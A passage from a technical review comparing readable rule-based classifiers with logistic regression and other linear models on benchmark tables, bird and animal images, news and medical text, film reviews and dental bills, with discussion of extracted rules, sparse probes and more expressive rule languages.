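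EBM's narrow lead suggests that curves help a little on typical tables, and that joining conditions adds less than one would expect from banana or ring. This isn't a clean test either, because EBM can include some pairs of features. EBM's curves consist of small steps, and one could write each step as a rule that tests one feature, such as "IF age is between 40 and 42 THEN add 0.3". The most accurate readable classifier in this benchmark is therefore close to a weighted rule set, although it would have so many rules that people look at graphs of the curves instead.

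### Can anyone predict the winner?

Billa and colleagues tried to predict which of two methods would do better on a dataset, using properties such as the number of rows and features, the balance of the classes, and how often a case's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. They trained a random forest to estimate the difference in F1 for every pair of methods. For most pairs it did no better than always guessing the average difference.

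When a single feature separates the classes well, logistic regression moves up the ranking and ordinary decision trees move down. This seems odd, since one good feature is what a short rule needs. Perhaps every method finds that feature, and the ranking then depends on small adjustments, which are easier to make with weights than with splits.

This result casts doubt on the correlation of −0.37 from the thirty tables, because it covers 79 datasets and found no useful signal in the number of features. The explanation based on boundary shape could still be right, since the number of columns is a poor measure of shape and the more elaborate measures apparently are too.

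The results were quite different on the 137 datasets where the models had to predict a number instead of a class. The linear models came last, behind decision trees, and the random forest could predict the differences from the datasets' properties. A linear model can classify cases correctly even where the true relationship is curved, because it only needs to put each case on the right side of a boundary. When it has to predict the value itself, any departure from the curve adds to its error.

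### When one feature is enough

Small rule sets often do well because many datasets don't need anything more. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested 1R, a program that uses only one feature. To choose that feature, 1R divides each feature's values into groups, predicts the most common class in each group, and keeps the feature with the fewest errors on the training data. To stop 1R from memorising the data, Holte required nearly every interval of a numeric feature to contain at least a handful of examples of the same class.

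On 16 datasets, 1R's one-feature rules were on average 5.7 points less accurate than the decision trees of C4, a leading program at the time. Much of that gap came from two datasets: chess endgames, where 1R scored 67.6% and C4 99.2%, and a small soybean disease dataset, where 1R scored 81.0% and C4 97.5%. Nearly all the features in the chess data have only two values, so a rule based on one of them can do little more than split the positions into two groups. On the other 14 datasets, the average gap was 3.1 points.

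Holte did not compare 1R with logistic regression, but the mathematics of weighted sums suggests why a single feature can come close to one. Take five features that follow a normal distribution, are equally important and have the same scale. The share of cases in which the sign of one feature agrees with the sign of their sum is

1 − arccos(r)/π

where r is the correlation between the feature and the sum. If the features are unrelated, they agree in 65% of cases. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, agreement rises to 78%, and with a correlation of 0.8 it reaches 87%. Unequal weights have a similar effect. When the features are unrelated but one has three times the weight of each of the others, that feature agrees with the sum in 81% of cases. The loss in accuracy is usually smaller than the disagreement, because the feature and the sum mostly disagree on close calls, which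 the sum often gets wrong too.

Measurements in real tables often carry much of the same information. For example, a tumour's radius, perimeter and area are nearly the same feature. Text is harder for rules, because most words are absent from most documents, and a rule about one word has no evidence to use when that word is absent.

Some of the small accuracy gaps Holte found between 1R and C4 are less impressive than they look. In the hypothyroid dataset, 95.2% of the cases belong to the larger class. 1R was 97.2% accurate and C4 99.1%, a gap of under two points, but 1R made about three times as many errors. On the breast cancer and hepatitis datasets, 1R was less accurate than always guessing the larger class.

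### How much data each side needs

The better-performing method can also change as the training set grows. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared the two methods using learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training examples. Logistic regression tended to do better on small training sets and decision trees on large ones, often even when the small and large sets came from the same problem.

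This is consistent with the made-up example in the theory section, where a single rule beat a linear model with 1,001 weights on small samples. In both cases, the model with more to learn runs short of data. On a typical table, logistic regression has perhaps a dozen weights, while the tree may have more than a hundred leaves. A tree with 175 leaves that learns from 1,200 rows has only about seven examples per leaf.

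Whether seven examples are enough to label a leaf depends on how noisy the problem is. If 90% of all cases that reach a leaf belong to one class, the majority among seven examples will be wrong in only 0.3% of leaves, but this rises to 29% if the true share is 60%. Noisy problems therefore favour logistic regression for longer as the training set grows, since it uses all the rows to estimate each weight.

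On the thirty tables, FERL-deep's lead had almost no correlation with the number of rows (0.11). This doesn't refute Perlich and colleagues, because a comparison between datasets mixes the effect of size with everything else that distinguishes, say, banana from twonorm. Growing the training set within one problem is the better experiment because it holds those differences constant. It also shows that if the linear model wins on a pilot sample, the rules may still overtake it with more data.

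### Rules taken from tree ensembles

Random forests and gradient boosting beat every other method on the thirty tables, outscoring FERL-deep by at least two points and logistic regression by more than four. A weighted sum of ten rules extracted from such an ensemble can keep most of the ensemble's performance.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* includes a case study of this kind on 21,023 intensive care admissions, with 217 features. The task was to predict how many days each patient would stay. The measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains.

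| Model | R² on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Linear regression with an L1 penalty | 0.19 |
| One decision tree | 0.21 |
| Ten weighted rules from the ensemble | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of 1,000 trees | 0.32 |

A doctor using the ten rules starts from the average stay and adds or subtracts days for each rule that applies to the patient. One rule adds 2.35 days for patients who were on a mechanical ventilator in the first 24 hours, had no non-invasive breathing support, and did not come through the cardiac surgery unit. On 25 other datasets, the extracted sets of ten rules had a lower R² than the full ensemble, with a median drop of about 10%.

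These are all predictions of numbers, where linear models do badly anyway, and the linear regression had none of the thresholds or combinations that the ensemble found. A fair comparison would use a linear regression that included them. The ten weighted rules are already such a model, so the case study is better evidence for the value of good features than for the if-then format.

In *SR4-Fit*, Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) report a similar result for classification. SR4-Fit extracts rules from a random forest and fits a sparse logistic regression to those rules and the original features. Its average F1 on six public datasets was 0.816. RuleFit, an older method with the same basic design, reached 0.812, while a single decision tree reached 0.775 and a random forest 0.832. SR4-Fit therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the single tree and the forest. With only six datasets, the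 difference between SR4-Fit and RuleFit is too small to mean much.

### Size, tuning and the missing columns

The thirty-dataset ranking compares models that differ in size as well as method. One model has six rules and another has 143. The largest in the study, a fuzzy rule learner called FUCS, averaged 1,483 rules and reached 78.6% accuracy. Within the FERL family, going from 43 rules to 143 raised accuracy by four points. For someone who can work with only about twenty rules, the relevant results are those for FIGS and NeuRules rather than the top-ranked model.

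The comparison lists no size for logistic regression, although the model is often small. With ten features and two classes it has ten weights and a bias, so on many of these datasets it is smaller than the rule sets. On the heart disease data it was compact and about five points more accurate. Its size grows with the number of classes, reaching 640 weights for ten handwritten digits and 64 features.

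Tuning can change results by as much as the differences between methods. Dash and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the length of each rule set, which gave 78.9% accuracy on the heart data. The best length would have given 81.3%, about halfway to logistic regression's 83.6%, but identifying it required the test results. The paper introducing IGANN reported that it could outperform EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues often found the opposite, and they attribute the earlier result to a setting that stopped EBM from using any pairs of features.

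The biggest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't cover the large dense models with which this comparison began. None of the thirty tables has more than 64 features, while a text classifier may have a million. Logistic regression is at a disadvantage whenever the boundary between classes is curved, and in a narrow table it has few features to add up in compensation. Twonorm, with its 20 equally weak features, is the closest of the thirty to a text classification problem, and the best rule learner lost by the widest margin there. Logistic regression also did better on most of the image tasks in the same paper, where it could use many more features for each decision.

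## Text and image tasks with many weak features

News stories, medical abstracts and bird photographs are a better test than the benchmark tables of whether rules lose the most accuracy when the evidence is spread over many features. On these tasks, dense linear models were usually more accurate than rules, by about 2 to 11 points. Rules were about as accurate where one or two keywords identified the class.

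### Birds and animals with named attributes

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez made the cleanest comparison by giving every classifier the same inputs. They used concept bottleneck models, which classify an image in two steps. First, a neural network estimates the probability that the image shows each attribute on a list, such as a hooked bill or striped wings. A second classifier then chooses the class from those probabilities alone. The second classifier is usually a logistic regression, but a set of rules can replace it without changing anything else.

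The images came from two collections. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and the researchers also used a version with 20 classes. AwA2 contains 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Second classifier | CUB-20 | CUB-200 | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all attributes | 88.5 | 70.7 | 95.8 |
| FERL-deep (rule tree) | 86.3 | 65.2 | 94.9 |
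| CART (ordinary decision tree) | 85.6 | 64.8 | 94.5 |
| Logistic regression, as many attributes as FERL-deep | 74.2 | 58.1 | 95.8 |

With 200 species, logistic regression beat the best rules by 5.5 points, which is much larger than the variation between runs. The 2.3-point gap with 20 species is less certain because FERL-deep's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On the animals, the gap was under a point.

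FERL-deep could have at most 200 rules, which is one per species on CUB-200 but ten per species on CUB-20. This limit may explain part of the difference between the two bird tasks.

All these figures depend on correcting the attribute probabilities with isotonic regression, which adjusts each attribute's scores so that, for example, about 70% of the images with a score of 0.7 have the attribute. Without this step, FERL-deep's accuracy on CUB-200 was only 59.4%, 11 points below logistic regression, whose accuracy hardly changed. Half of that gap came from the badly scaled probabilities.

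### Was the limited linear model a fair baseline?

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that logistic regression won because it used more attributes for each decision. Their evidence is the last row of the table. When they restricted logistic regression to the number of attributes in the FERL tree, it fell 7 points behind the tree on CUB-200 and 12 points behind on CUB-20. (On AwA2 the restriction had no effect, and the linear model stayed slightly ahead.)

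This baseline is probably too harsh, because a tree can test different attributes for different inputs. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of bird. The tree first tests whether the bird has webbed feet. If it does, a hooked bill separates cormorants from ducks. If it doesn't, a red breast separates robins from sparrows. The tree tests only two attributes for any one bird, but it uses three in total.

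A linear model with all three attributes can also classify every bird correctly. If it uses only webbed feet and hooked bills, it can't tell robins from sparrows, so its accuracy drops to 75%. How fair the limit is depends on whether it counts all the attributes in the tree or only those on one path. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez don't give the number they used or explain how they chose which attributes the linear model kept.

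Even if attributes were counted over the whole tree, the linear model would still have one fixed list for all 200 species. It would be fairer to give each species its own short list of attributes with non-zero weights, because a reader who wants to know why the model chose "cormorant" needs only the weights for cormorants and perhaps for the runner-up.

The restricted model shows that logistic regression's accuracy on birds depends on many attributes, not just the few with the largest weights, so explaining its decisions by listing only those few leaves out much of what makes it accurate. The full model is also hard to read, with 85 × 50 = 4,250 weights for AwA2.

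### News stories and medical abstracts

The same question arose in text classification in the 1990s. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998) reports that researchers had already tried regression, Bayesian classifiers, decision trees, neural networks and rule learners on the task.

In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, Joachims (1997) argued for weighted sums over nearly the whole vocabulary. A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the weights that separate the two classes with the widest margin. This keeps the weights small, much as L2 regularisation does. Joachims compared it with several older methods, including C4.5, which learned a decision tree and turned it into simplified rules.

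The first test used Reuters news stories from 1987, with 9,603 for training, 3,299 for testing, and 90 topics. The second used medical abstracts from the Ohsumed collection, with 10,000 for training, 10,000 for testing, and 23 disease groups. The features were word stems, 9,947 for Reuters and 15,561 for Ohsumed. Joachims measured performance by the break-even point, which is the value of precision and recall when the classifier's threshold is set to make them equal.

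| Task | C4.5 | Linear SVM | C4.5 minus SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| money-fx (currency markets) | 69.4 | 66.9 | +2.5 |
| wheat | 85.5 | 83.1 | +2.4 |
| corn | 87.7 | 86.0 | +1.7 |
| ship | 80.9 | 82.0 | −1.1 |
| earn (company earnings) | 96.1 | 98.2 | −2.1 |
| grain | 89.1 | 91.3 | −2.2 |
| acq (company takeovers) | 85.3 | 92.6 | −7.3 |
| trade | 59.2 | 69.2 | −10.0 |
| crude (crude oil) | 75.5 | 86.0 | −10.5 |
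| interest (interest rates) | 49.1 | 69.8 | −20.7 |
| All 90 Reuters topics | 79.4 | 84.2 | −4.8 |
| All 23 Ohsumed groups | 50.0 | 60.7 | −10.7 |

The results largely fit the idea that C4.5 loses more accuracy when the evidence is spread thinly over many words. Joachims notes that the word "wheat" is a very good predictor of the wheat topic, and C4.5 was ahead on wheat and corn. It was far behind on interest rates, perhaps because "interest" also appears in stories about companies interested in a takeover. Words are less directly linked to categories in the medical abstracts, and C4.5's overall loss there was more than twice as large as on Reuters. Currency markets are the exception, since no single word obviously identifies that topic.

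C4.5 performed best when limited to 1,000 words on Reuters and 500 on Ohsumed, where it overfitted badly when given more. Joachims chose these numbers from the test results, which, if anything, overstates C4.5's performance.

When Joachims let the SVM use products of word pairs as well as single words, the break-even point rose from 84.2 to 85.1 on Reuters and from 60.7 to 64.7 on Ohsumed. Combinations of words therefore carry extra evidence, particularly in Ohsumed's medical abstracts. But the SVM added this to the evidence from all the other words, whereas C4.5 could use only a few.

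### What the weak words contribute

To show that the evidence is spread across many words, Joachims ranked all the Reuters words by how much information each one gives about whether a story is about a takeover. He then trained naive Bayes classifiers on separate bands of the ranking, such as words 1 to 200 or 201 to 500. Even a classifier trained only on the words ranked after the first 4,000 did much better than random. Joachims inferred that a good classifier should combine many words, and that discarding most of them is likely to lose information.

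The weak words in this experiment might only repeat information already in the strong ones. Joachims thought this unlikely but did not test it. Adding the bottom band to a classifier that already had the top 4,000 words would have been more informative. He also tested only one topic, takeovers, on which C4.5 trailed the SVM by a wide margin.

An invented example illustrates how useful weak words can be together. Suppose 5% of documents are relevant, and each of 200 words appears independently in 5% of the relevant documents and 0.5% of the others. Each word is of little use alone, because 95% of relevant documents lack it.

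| Classifier | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 32 rules of one word each | 81% | 22% |
| 995 rules of two words each, chosen at random | 83% | 65% |
| At least 5 of the 200 words | 97% | 94% |

A set of 32 rules, one for each word, finds most of the relevant documents but also matches many irrelevant ones. Rules that require two words are more precise, but each matches far fewer documents, so it takes about a thousand of them to reach the same recall. Counting how many of the 32 words appear in a document works much better, because relevant documents contain ten of them on average and other documents contain one. This is the majority example from the theory section with realistic word frequencies. Real words are not independent, so the advantage of counting will usually be smaller.

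The results on held-out documents are stronger evidence for linear models than Joachims's further argument that a weighted sum can separate the relevant and irrelevant documents without error in every Ohsumed category. Ohsumed has 15,561 word features and only 10,000 training documents, and with more features than documents, a weighted sum can usually fit any labels, including random ones.

### When rules beat the linear model

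Cohen and Singer (1999), in *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same Reuters stories. They tested RIPPER, a program that learns one rule at a time. It adds words to a rule until the rule covers no negative examples in two thirds of the training data, then uses the other third to cut the rule back. It then removes the positive examples the rule covers and starts the next rule. For headlines about Ireland, RIPPER learned rules such as "IF the headline contains 'ira' AND 'killed' THEN Ireland".

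Cohen and Singer argued that rules, unlike a weighted sum over single words, can capture how a word's meaning depends on its context. They compared the rule learner RIPPER with two methods that use weighted sums. Rocchio's algorithm builds its weights from the average word frequencies in relevant and irrelevant documents. Sleeping-experts starts with equal weights and reduces a word's weight each time the word leads to a wrong prediction. It can also use short phrases instead of words, including phrases with gaps.

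| Method | What it combines | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Rocchio | weighted single words | 77.6 |
| Sleeping-experts | weighted single words | 79.8 |
| RIPPER | rules | 81.9 |
| Sleeping-experts | weighted phrases of up to three words | 82.7 |

RIPPER beat both linear models that used single words as features, but Joachims's linear SVM reached 84.2 on the same split of the stories. The comparison with Joachims's result is rough because the two papers prepared the text differently and counted slightly different sets of topics. Still, the most likely explanation for RIPPER's win is that the linear models Cohen and Singer tested were weak.

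Rocchio's algorithm sets every negative weight to zero, so it can't count any word as evidence against a topic. It is also sensitive to its settings. On eight Reuters topics, Cohen and Singer found that the best settings for each topic would have cut Rocchio's error rate from 2.6% to 1.2%. But they could identify those settings only by looking at the test data. Choosing settings on the training data lowered the error rate only to 2.5%.

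Rocchio's accuracy also depended on its threshold. On a collection of news agency headlines, its F1 was 0.41 with a threshold that minimised errors and 0.52 with one chosen to maximise F1. RIPPER still did better, with an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the best linear model over single words.

Headlines suit rules because they are short. In a similar collection that Cohen and Singer used, headlines average nine words, so a linear model has few weights to add up for each one, even though the vocabulary has 67,331 words. The number of useful features in each input probably matters more than the number in the whole dataset.

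The phrase version of sleeping-experts beat the rules in most of Cohen and Singer's comparisons. On Reuters its lead over RIPPER was under a point with the split in the table, but eight points (76.9 against 68.9) with another split of the same stories. RIPPER was ahead by nearly four points (79.5 against 75.9) on an older version of the collection that left out stories without a topic. The phrase version is a weighted sum of phrase features, with more than 1.8 million phrases for the Ireland topic alone. So context improved the results even when it wasn't written as rules.

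Rules also matched or beat linear models in two smaller studies. In *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail*, William Cohen found keyword rules and a method based on word weights about equally good at sorting personal email. In *A Case Study in Using Linguistic Phrases for Text Categorization on the WWW*, Fürnkranz, Mitchell and Riloff (1998) sorted university web pages into seven classes. RIPPER's rules were 77.8% accurate, compared with 45.7% for naive Bayes, which is also a weighted sum over words.

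The very large gap between naive Bayes and RIPPER is weak evidence about rules. Always guessing the class "other" would have been right on 73.8% of the test pages, and RIPPER was four points more accurate than that. Naive Bayes put only 1,216 pages in "other", although 3,067 belonged there. Correcting for how common each class is might have removed much of its disadvantage.

### Film reviews and dental bills

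Large vocabularies can still be a practical obstacle for rule learners. Nössig, Hell and Moser (2024), in *Rule by Rule*, worked with a German health insurer that wanted readable reasons for its decisions on bills. Their programs ran out of memory when using every word, so they limited the vocabulary and expanded it only when necessary.

Their method first learns one rule from an eighth of the available words and phrases. If fewer than 90% of the rule's predictions are right on validation data, it doubles the vocabulary, adds the false alarms to the training data and tries again, up to five times. They used it with two older rule learners, RIPPER and FOIL.

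One experiment used 50,000 film reviews, which a program had to label positive or negative. One of the rules was "IF 'bad' AND NOT 'great' AND NOT 'like' THEN negative". Accuracy was 79.3% with FOIL and 75.0% with RIPPER, which could handle only 20,000 of the more than 70,000 words and phrases. No rule applied to about a quarter of the test reviews, so for those the program used the rule whose conditions came closest to holding.

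Nössig and colleagues did not include a linear model, but they cite a readable method that scores a review with a weighted combination of words. Pryzant and colleagues reported an F1 of up to 89.4% for that method, compared with the 76.5% that Nössig and colleagues reported for their own. The two studies used different versions of the data, so the 13-point gap is only weak evidence that weighted sums work better than rules on reviews. Such an advantage would make sense, because reviewers express an opinion in many small ways and often mix praise with complaints.

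The insurance task was to identify the type of service on each line of a dental bill, using nearly a million examples. Here the rules did not have to cover every line, and a person would handle the rest.

| FOIL rules in use | Lines classified | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232,476 | 175,515 | 75.5% |
| At least 60% reliable on validation data | 155,634 | 142,798 | 91.8% |
| At least 90% reliable on validation data | 119,635 | 115,697 | 96.7% |

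When only the most reliable rules were kept, they covered about half of the test lines and were right on nearly 97% of them. The same filter worked poorly on the film reviews. With FOIL, it raised precision only from 82.8% to 84.8%. With RIPPER, precision rose from 78.7% to 88.4%, but the remaining rules covered just 19% of the reviews. Bills repeat standard terms, so a few words can classify many lines, but reviews contain few decisive words. An insurer whose staff can handle the lines that the rules don't cover may be satisfied with rules even if a linear model would be more accurate overall.

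The memory problem comes from the software, not from rules themselves. Nössig and colleagues needed 205 GiB of memory to run standard FOIL on the bills with a vocabulary of only 8,000 words. In the 1990s, Cohen and Singer trained RIPPER on 319,463 headlines with the full vocabulary of 67,331 words. They stored each headline as a list of the words it contained, instead of as a row in a table with a column for every word.

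### Fewer features that each do more

The features so far have been simple, such as words. A language model can now read a whole text and score it on a quality that would otherwise take many word features to detect. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) tested how many of these scored features it takes to match a long list of hand-made ones in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice*.

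Their data come from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changed their mind. The task is to tell which of two replies to the same post succeeded. To find features, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of exchanges and describe how they differed. They grouped its descriptions into 29 features, such as "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone". A statistical model then estimated how consistently the comparisons ranked the exchanges on each feature, and 16 features passed this check.

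The language model next scored every exchange from 0 to 10 on each feature, and an L1-regularised logistic regression predicted the winning reply from these scores. The table shows accuracy on 800 held-out pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

| Features | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made (word overlap, style, word statistics) | 3,205 | 63.8 |
| Discovered | 29 | 62.6 |
| Discovered and reliable | 16 | 62.1 |
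| Embeddings (unreadable numbers from a neural network) | 3,072 | 61.6 |
| Proposed by a language model that saw no data | 16 | 61.3 |
| Proposed by a language model that saw a sample | 42 | 59.9 |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3 |

Going from 3,205 features to 16 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Each model's accuracy has a margin of error of more than three points. If exactly one of the two models is right on about 30% of the pairs, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from two points in favour of the 16 features to five points in favour of the 3,205. The true loss could therefore be zero, or as large as the rules' loss on the 200 bird species.

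The task also limits how large the loss can be. Reply length alone gets 59.3% accuracy, and the other hand-made features add at most four or five points. Whether someone changes their mind presumably depends on a lot that isn't in the text.

Arnaudo and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of features, averaging over random subsets of each list. At equal size, subsets of the reliable features beat subsets of all 29 by about one point. With 16 features each, the reliable subsets beat those from the model that saw a sample by 4.2 points. The features proposed without any data did well in very small sets, but accuracy soon stopped improving as more were added because they overlapped heavily. The 16 of them contained about as much variety as four unrelated features, compared with six to eight for the discovered ones, so the number of features on a list is a poor guide to how much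 evidence it contains.

This study tests readable features rather than rules, because a logistic regression still adds up the scores. Part of the difficulty also moves into the language model, which has to combine many weak clues in the wording to score a reply on "concrete illustrations". A person can read the 16 weights and check whether a score looks reasonable, but can't trace that score back to the words. Rules have the same problem when a language model has to judge their conditions.

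### Readable features inside a language model

Researchers face a similar choice when they study language models. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect something, such as whether a statement is true. A dense probe is typically a logistic regression over all the numbers, which usually have no meaning individually.

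A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. People can often describe what activates a feature, such as "mentions of legal proceedings". A probe can then use a small selection of these features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse probes with ordinary ones on more than 100 datasets. The tests included conditions where readable features might be expected to help, such as few training examples, rare classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The sparse probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary probes and choosing the best method for each dataset did not consistently improve the results.

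Both kinds of probe are weighted sums, so this comparison, too, is between features, not between rules and sums. A rule set built on the same autoencoder would be limited to the same features and also couldn't add up their weighted values.

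## Experiments with more expressive rule languages

If rules lose accuracy because their language is too narrow, a more expressive language should recover some of it. Researchers have added weights and plain numeric terms, let a condition compare a small weighted sum with a threshold, allowed richer patterns over text, and written rules as computer programs or in ordinary English. Most of these changes raised accuracy or made the model smaller. In several experiments, though, a better method of finding rules helped more than the more expressive language did. Few of the studies include a dense linear model for comparison, so how much of the gap remains is usually unknown.

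### Numeric terms beside the rules

RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, grows hundreds of decision trees, turns their nodes into rules, and fits an L1-regularised linear model to these rules. The model can also include the raw numeric features, so a patient's score might rise by 0.02 for every year of age and by another 0.5 if a particular rule applies.

Wei, Dash and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, measured what the raw features add. Their own method starts with rules of one condition each and searches for longer ones. A new rule is worth adding if

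|Σ (predicted − actual)| / n > λ₀ + λ₁ × number of conditions

where the sum covers the training examples that satisfy the rule, n is the number of all training examples, and the right-hand side is the price of the rule. Suppose the model gives 50 of 1,000 borrowers a default probability of 0.3 each, and 25 of them default. The predictions add up to 15, which is 10 too low, so a rule covering exactly these people is worth adding at any price below 0.01.

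The group ran each method with and without the raw features on the 16 classification datasets of the 2018 rule-set study and on eight regression datasets. For classification, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best. Gradient boosting and the non-linear support vector machine are benchmarks whose models people can't interpret.

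| Method | Classification | Predicting numbers | Size (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-condition rules | 5.81 | 6.75 | 2.31 |
| One-condition rules + raw features | 4.75 | 5.00 | 2.56 |
| Rules of any length | 4.19 | 4.88 | 3.19 |
| Rules of any length + raw features | 3.56 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| RuleFit | 4.84 | 4.50 | 4.66 |
| RuleFit + raw features | 3.59 | 3.50 | 5.34 |
| Gradient boosting | 5.31 | 3.38 | |
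| Support vector machine | 4.00 | 5.00 | |

Raw features improved the average rank in every pair and barely changed the size of Wei and colleagues' own models. On abalone, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age, raw features raised R² from 51% to 55%, regardless of rule length. On banknote, they halved the size of the one-condition model and nearly eliminated its error.

Ranks exaggerate small differences, and most of the differences between these models are small. On a credit dataset, all six rule-based models had Brier scores between 0.178 and 0.180. A test across all eight classification methods gave a p-value of 0.08. RuleFit's ranks are also doubtful. The Python version the group used kept no rules on two datasets, and the RuleFit results for two unrelated datasets, pima and transfusion, are identical, which looks like a copying error.

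The one-condition model is a logistic regression over the same yes/no tests that the rules use, a comparison the 2018 study lacked. Allowing longer rules improved its Brier score on ten of the 16 datasets, made it worse on two and left it unchanged on four. Two of the gains were large, on musk (from 0.025 to 0.014) and on bank marketing (from 0.100 to 0.078). On bank marketing, however, the one-condition model had kept no rules and gave every customer the same probability, so poor tuning may explain that gain. Joining conditions with "and" therefore improves on thresholds alone, but usually not by much.

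Raw features help a model that already has thresholds because they can represent a linear trend with one weight. A rule such as "IF age is at least 40 THEN add 0.2" produces a single step, so approximating a straight line takes several rules. Wei and colleagues cut each feature at its deciles, which allows ten steps. If the feature is evenly spread, ten steps lose only 1/10², or 1%, of the line's variance, but they require nine rules, and the L1 penalty applies to each of them. With only three steps, the loss is 11%.

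Steps lose more of the variance when a feature is skewed. If incomes follow an exponential distribution, ten steps that each cover a tenth of people lose about 11% of the variance. Nearly all of that loss is in the top tenth, where one step covers a wide range of incomes.

These models are harder to read because no single line gives the full effect of a feature. If age has its own weight and also appears in four rules, a reader has to add up five terms to see how ten more years would change the prediction. Model size also varied greatly. If each rule counts as 1 plus 0.2 per condition, the version with rules of any length and raw features had an average size of 6 on the heart disease data and 1,348 on the musk data. Wei and colleagues suggest plotting the one-condition rules and raw features as curves and listing only the longer rules. They note that accuracy often rises steeply over the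 first few rules and then levels off, so a few dozen rules may be nearly as good as several hundred.

### Conditions that are small weighted sums

Adding numeric terms to the total doesn't help when a single condition in a rule depends on two features at once. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (Kusters, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the class depends partly on whether the ratio of two features exceeds 1. On a plot, that boundary is a sloping line, but a conjunction of ordinary thresholds is a rectangle, and RIPPER used nine rectangles to cover the region. The paper's neural network, which learns its own conditions and can be read as a plain rule set, needed one rule with two conditions.

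Rectangles approach a slope slowly. If cases are spread evenly over a square and the true boundary is its diagonal, the best set of n rectangles misclassifies

1 / (2(2n + 1))

of them. That is 17% with one rectangle and 2.6% with nine, and halving the error takes about twice as many rules. A condition that compares a weighted sum with a threshold gets the diagonal exactly right, since "x₀/x₁ is above 1" means the same as "x₀ − x₁ is above 0" when both are positive. If the features are yes/no tests and the weights are equal, such a condition is an M-of-N rule.

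On four public datasets, Kusters and colleagues got accuracy at least as high as that of ordinary rule learners, with fewer rules than most of them:

| Dataset | Linear conditions | CG (thresholds) | RIPPER (thresholds) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 86% (6 rules) | 84% (22) | 82% (27) | 87% |
| Heloc (credit) | 72% (3) | 69% (1) | 70% (12) | 71% |
| Adult (income) | 83% (2) | 83% (24) | 82% (20) | 84% |
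| House | 86% (5) | 84% (5) | 82% (41) | 89% |

The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so differences of a point or two may reflect how each group prepared the data.

Behzadimanesh and Le Bodic put such conditions into a weighted rule set. Their method, LLTBoost, adds one rule at a time and finds each condition with a small L1-regularised logistic regression. It adds another feature to a condition only if doing so reduces validation error enough. On a two-feature version of the banknote data, it learned a single rule. Each note starts with a score of 1.79, and the rule subtracts 3.85 if 2.81 times the variance plus 1.5 times the skewness is at least −0.28. A note that satisfies the condition therefore scores −2.06, which gives it an 11% probability of belonging to the positive class, compared with 86% for any other note.

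This one-rule model is a linear classifier. It differs from ordinary logistic regression only in that it outputs one of two probabilities instead of a continuous range. In this case, making the rule language more expressive results in a weighted sum again.

The researchers measure size by counting one unit for each rule, each threshold and each feature in a condition. The table shows the median size needed to reach the same test error, for five of their ten datasets.

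| Dataset | Ordinary thresholds | Linear conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 41 | 7 |
| Red wine | 43 | 9 |
| Banknote (all four features) | 30 | 6 |
| Magic | 43 | 19 |
| Car price | 25 | 20 |

The models with linear conditions were smaller on all ten datasets and less than half the size on eight. They were also more accurate at equal size. On the five classification datasets, the average error fell from about 17% to 13%, mostly because of banknote (9% to 1%), breast cancer (9% to 5%) and magic (24% to 20%). The error on liver disease did not fall.

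The same paper shows that these savings depend on the training method as well as the language. A second method, LTRNet, uses the same kind of conditions but trains them all together, as a neural network does. On red wine, it needed 116 units to reach the error that LLTBoost reached with 9, far more than ordinary thresholds required.

LLTBoost allows at most five features in a condition, which keeps the condition readable but limits its accuracy when many features each carry a little of the evidence. On twonorm, for example, a sum of five of the 20 equally weak features would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 97.7% for logistic regression. To close that gap, the model would have to combine several such conditions, as it would with ordinary rules.

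These smaller models may not be as easy to read as their unit counts suggest. The banknote rule counts as four units, but nobody can tell at a glance which notes satisfy it. Its features are also standardised, so "−0.28" refers to standard deviations from the mean, not to something that can be measured directly on a note. An ordinary rule such as "IF the variance is above 0.3" at least involves only one quantity. Neither Behzadimanesh and Le Bodic nor Kusters and colleagues asked readers which version they preferred.

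### Richer patterns over text

Rule languages for text have become more expressive by combining more kinds of evidence in one pattern. Odin already combined patterns over words with patterns over grammar (Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues, 2016). Its successor is mainly faster. *Odinson* (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and Bell, 2020) indexes the text in advance, so running a rule requires little slow matching. A pattern that follows grammatical links takes 2.8 seconds on 134 million sentences, nearly 150,000 times faster than Odin.

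Odin's grammar apparently already allowed most of the features that the biomedical conversion lost, so the main obstacle may have been running time or convenience. Odinson reduces running time, and its index suits bags of words particularly well because finding every sentence that contains "binds" takes one lookup. To learn how much of the four-point accuracy loss these features would recover, someone would have to repeat the conversion with them included.

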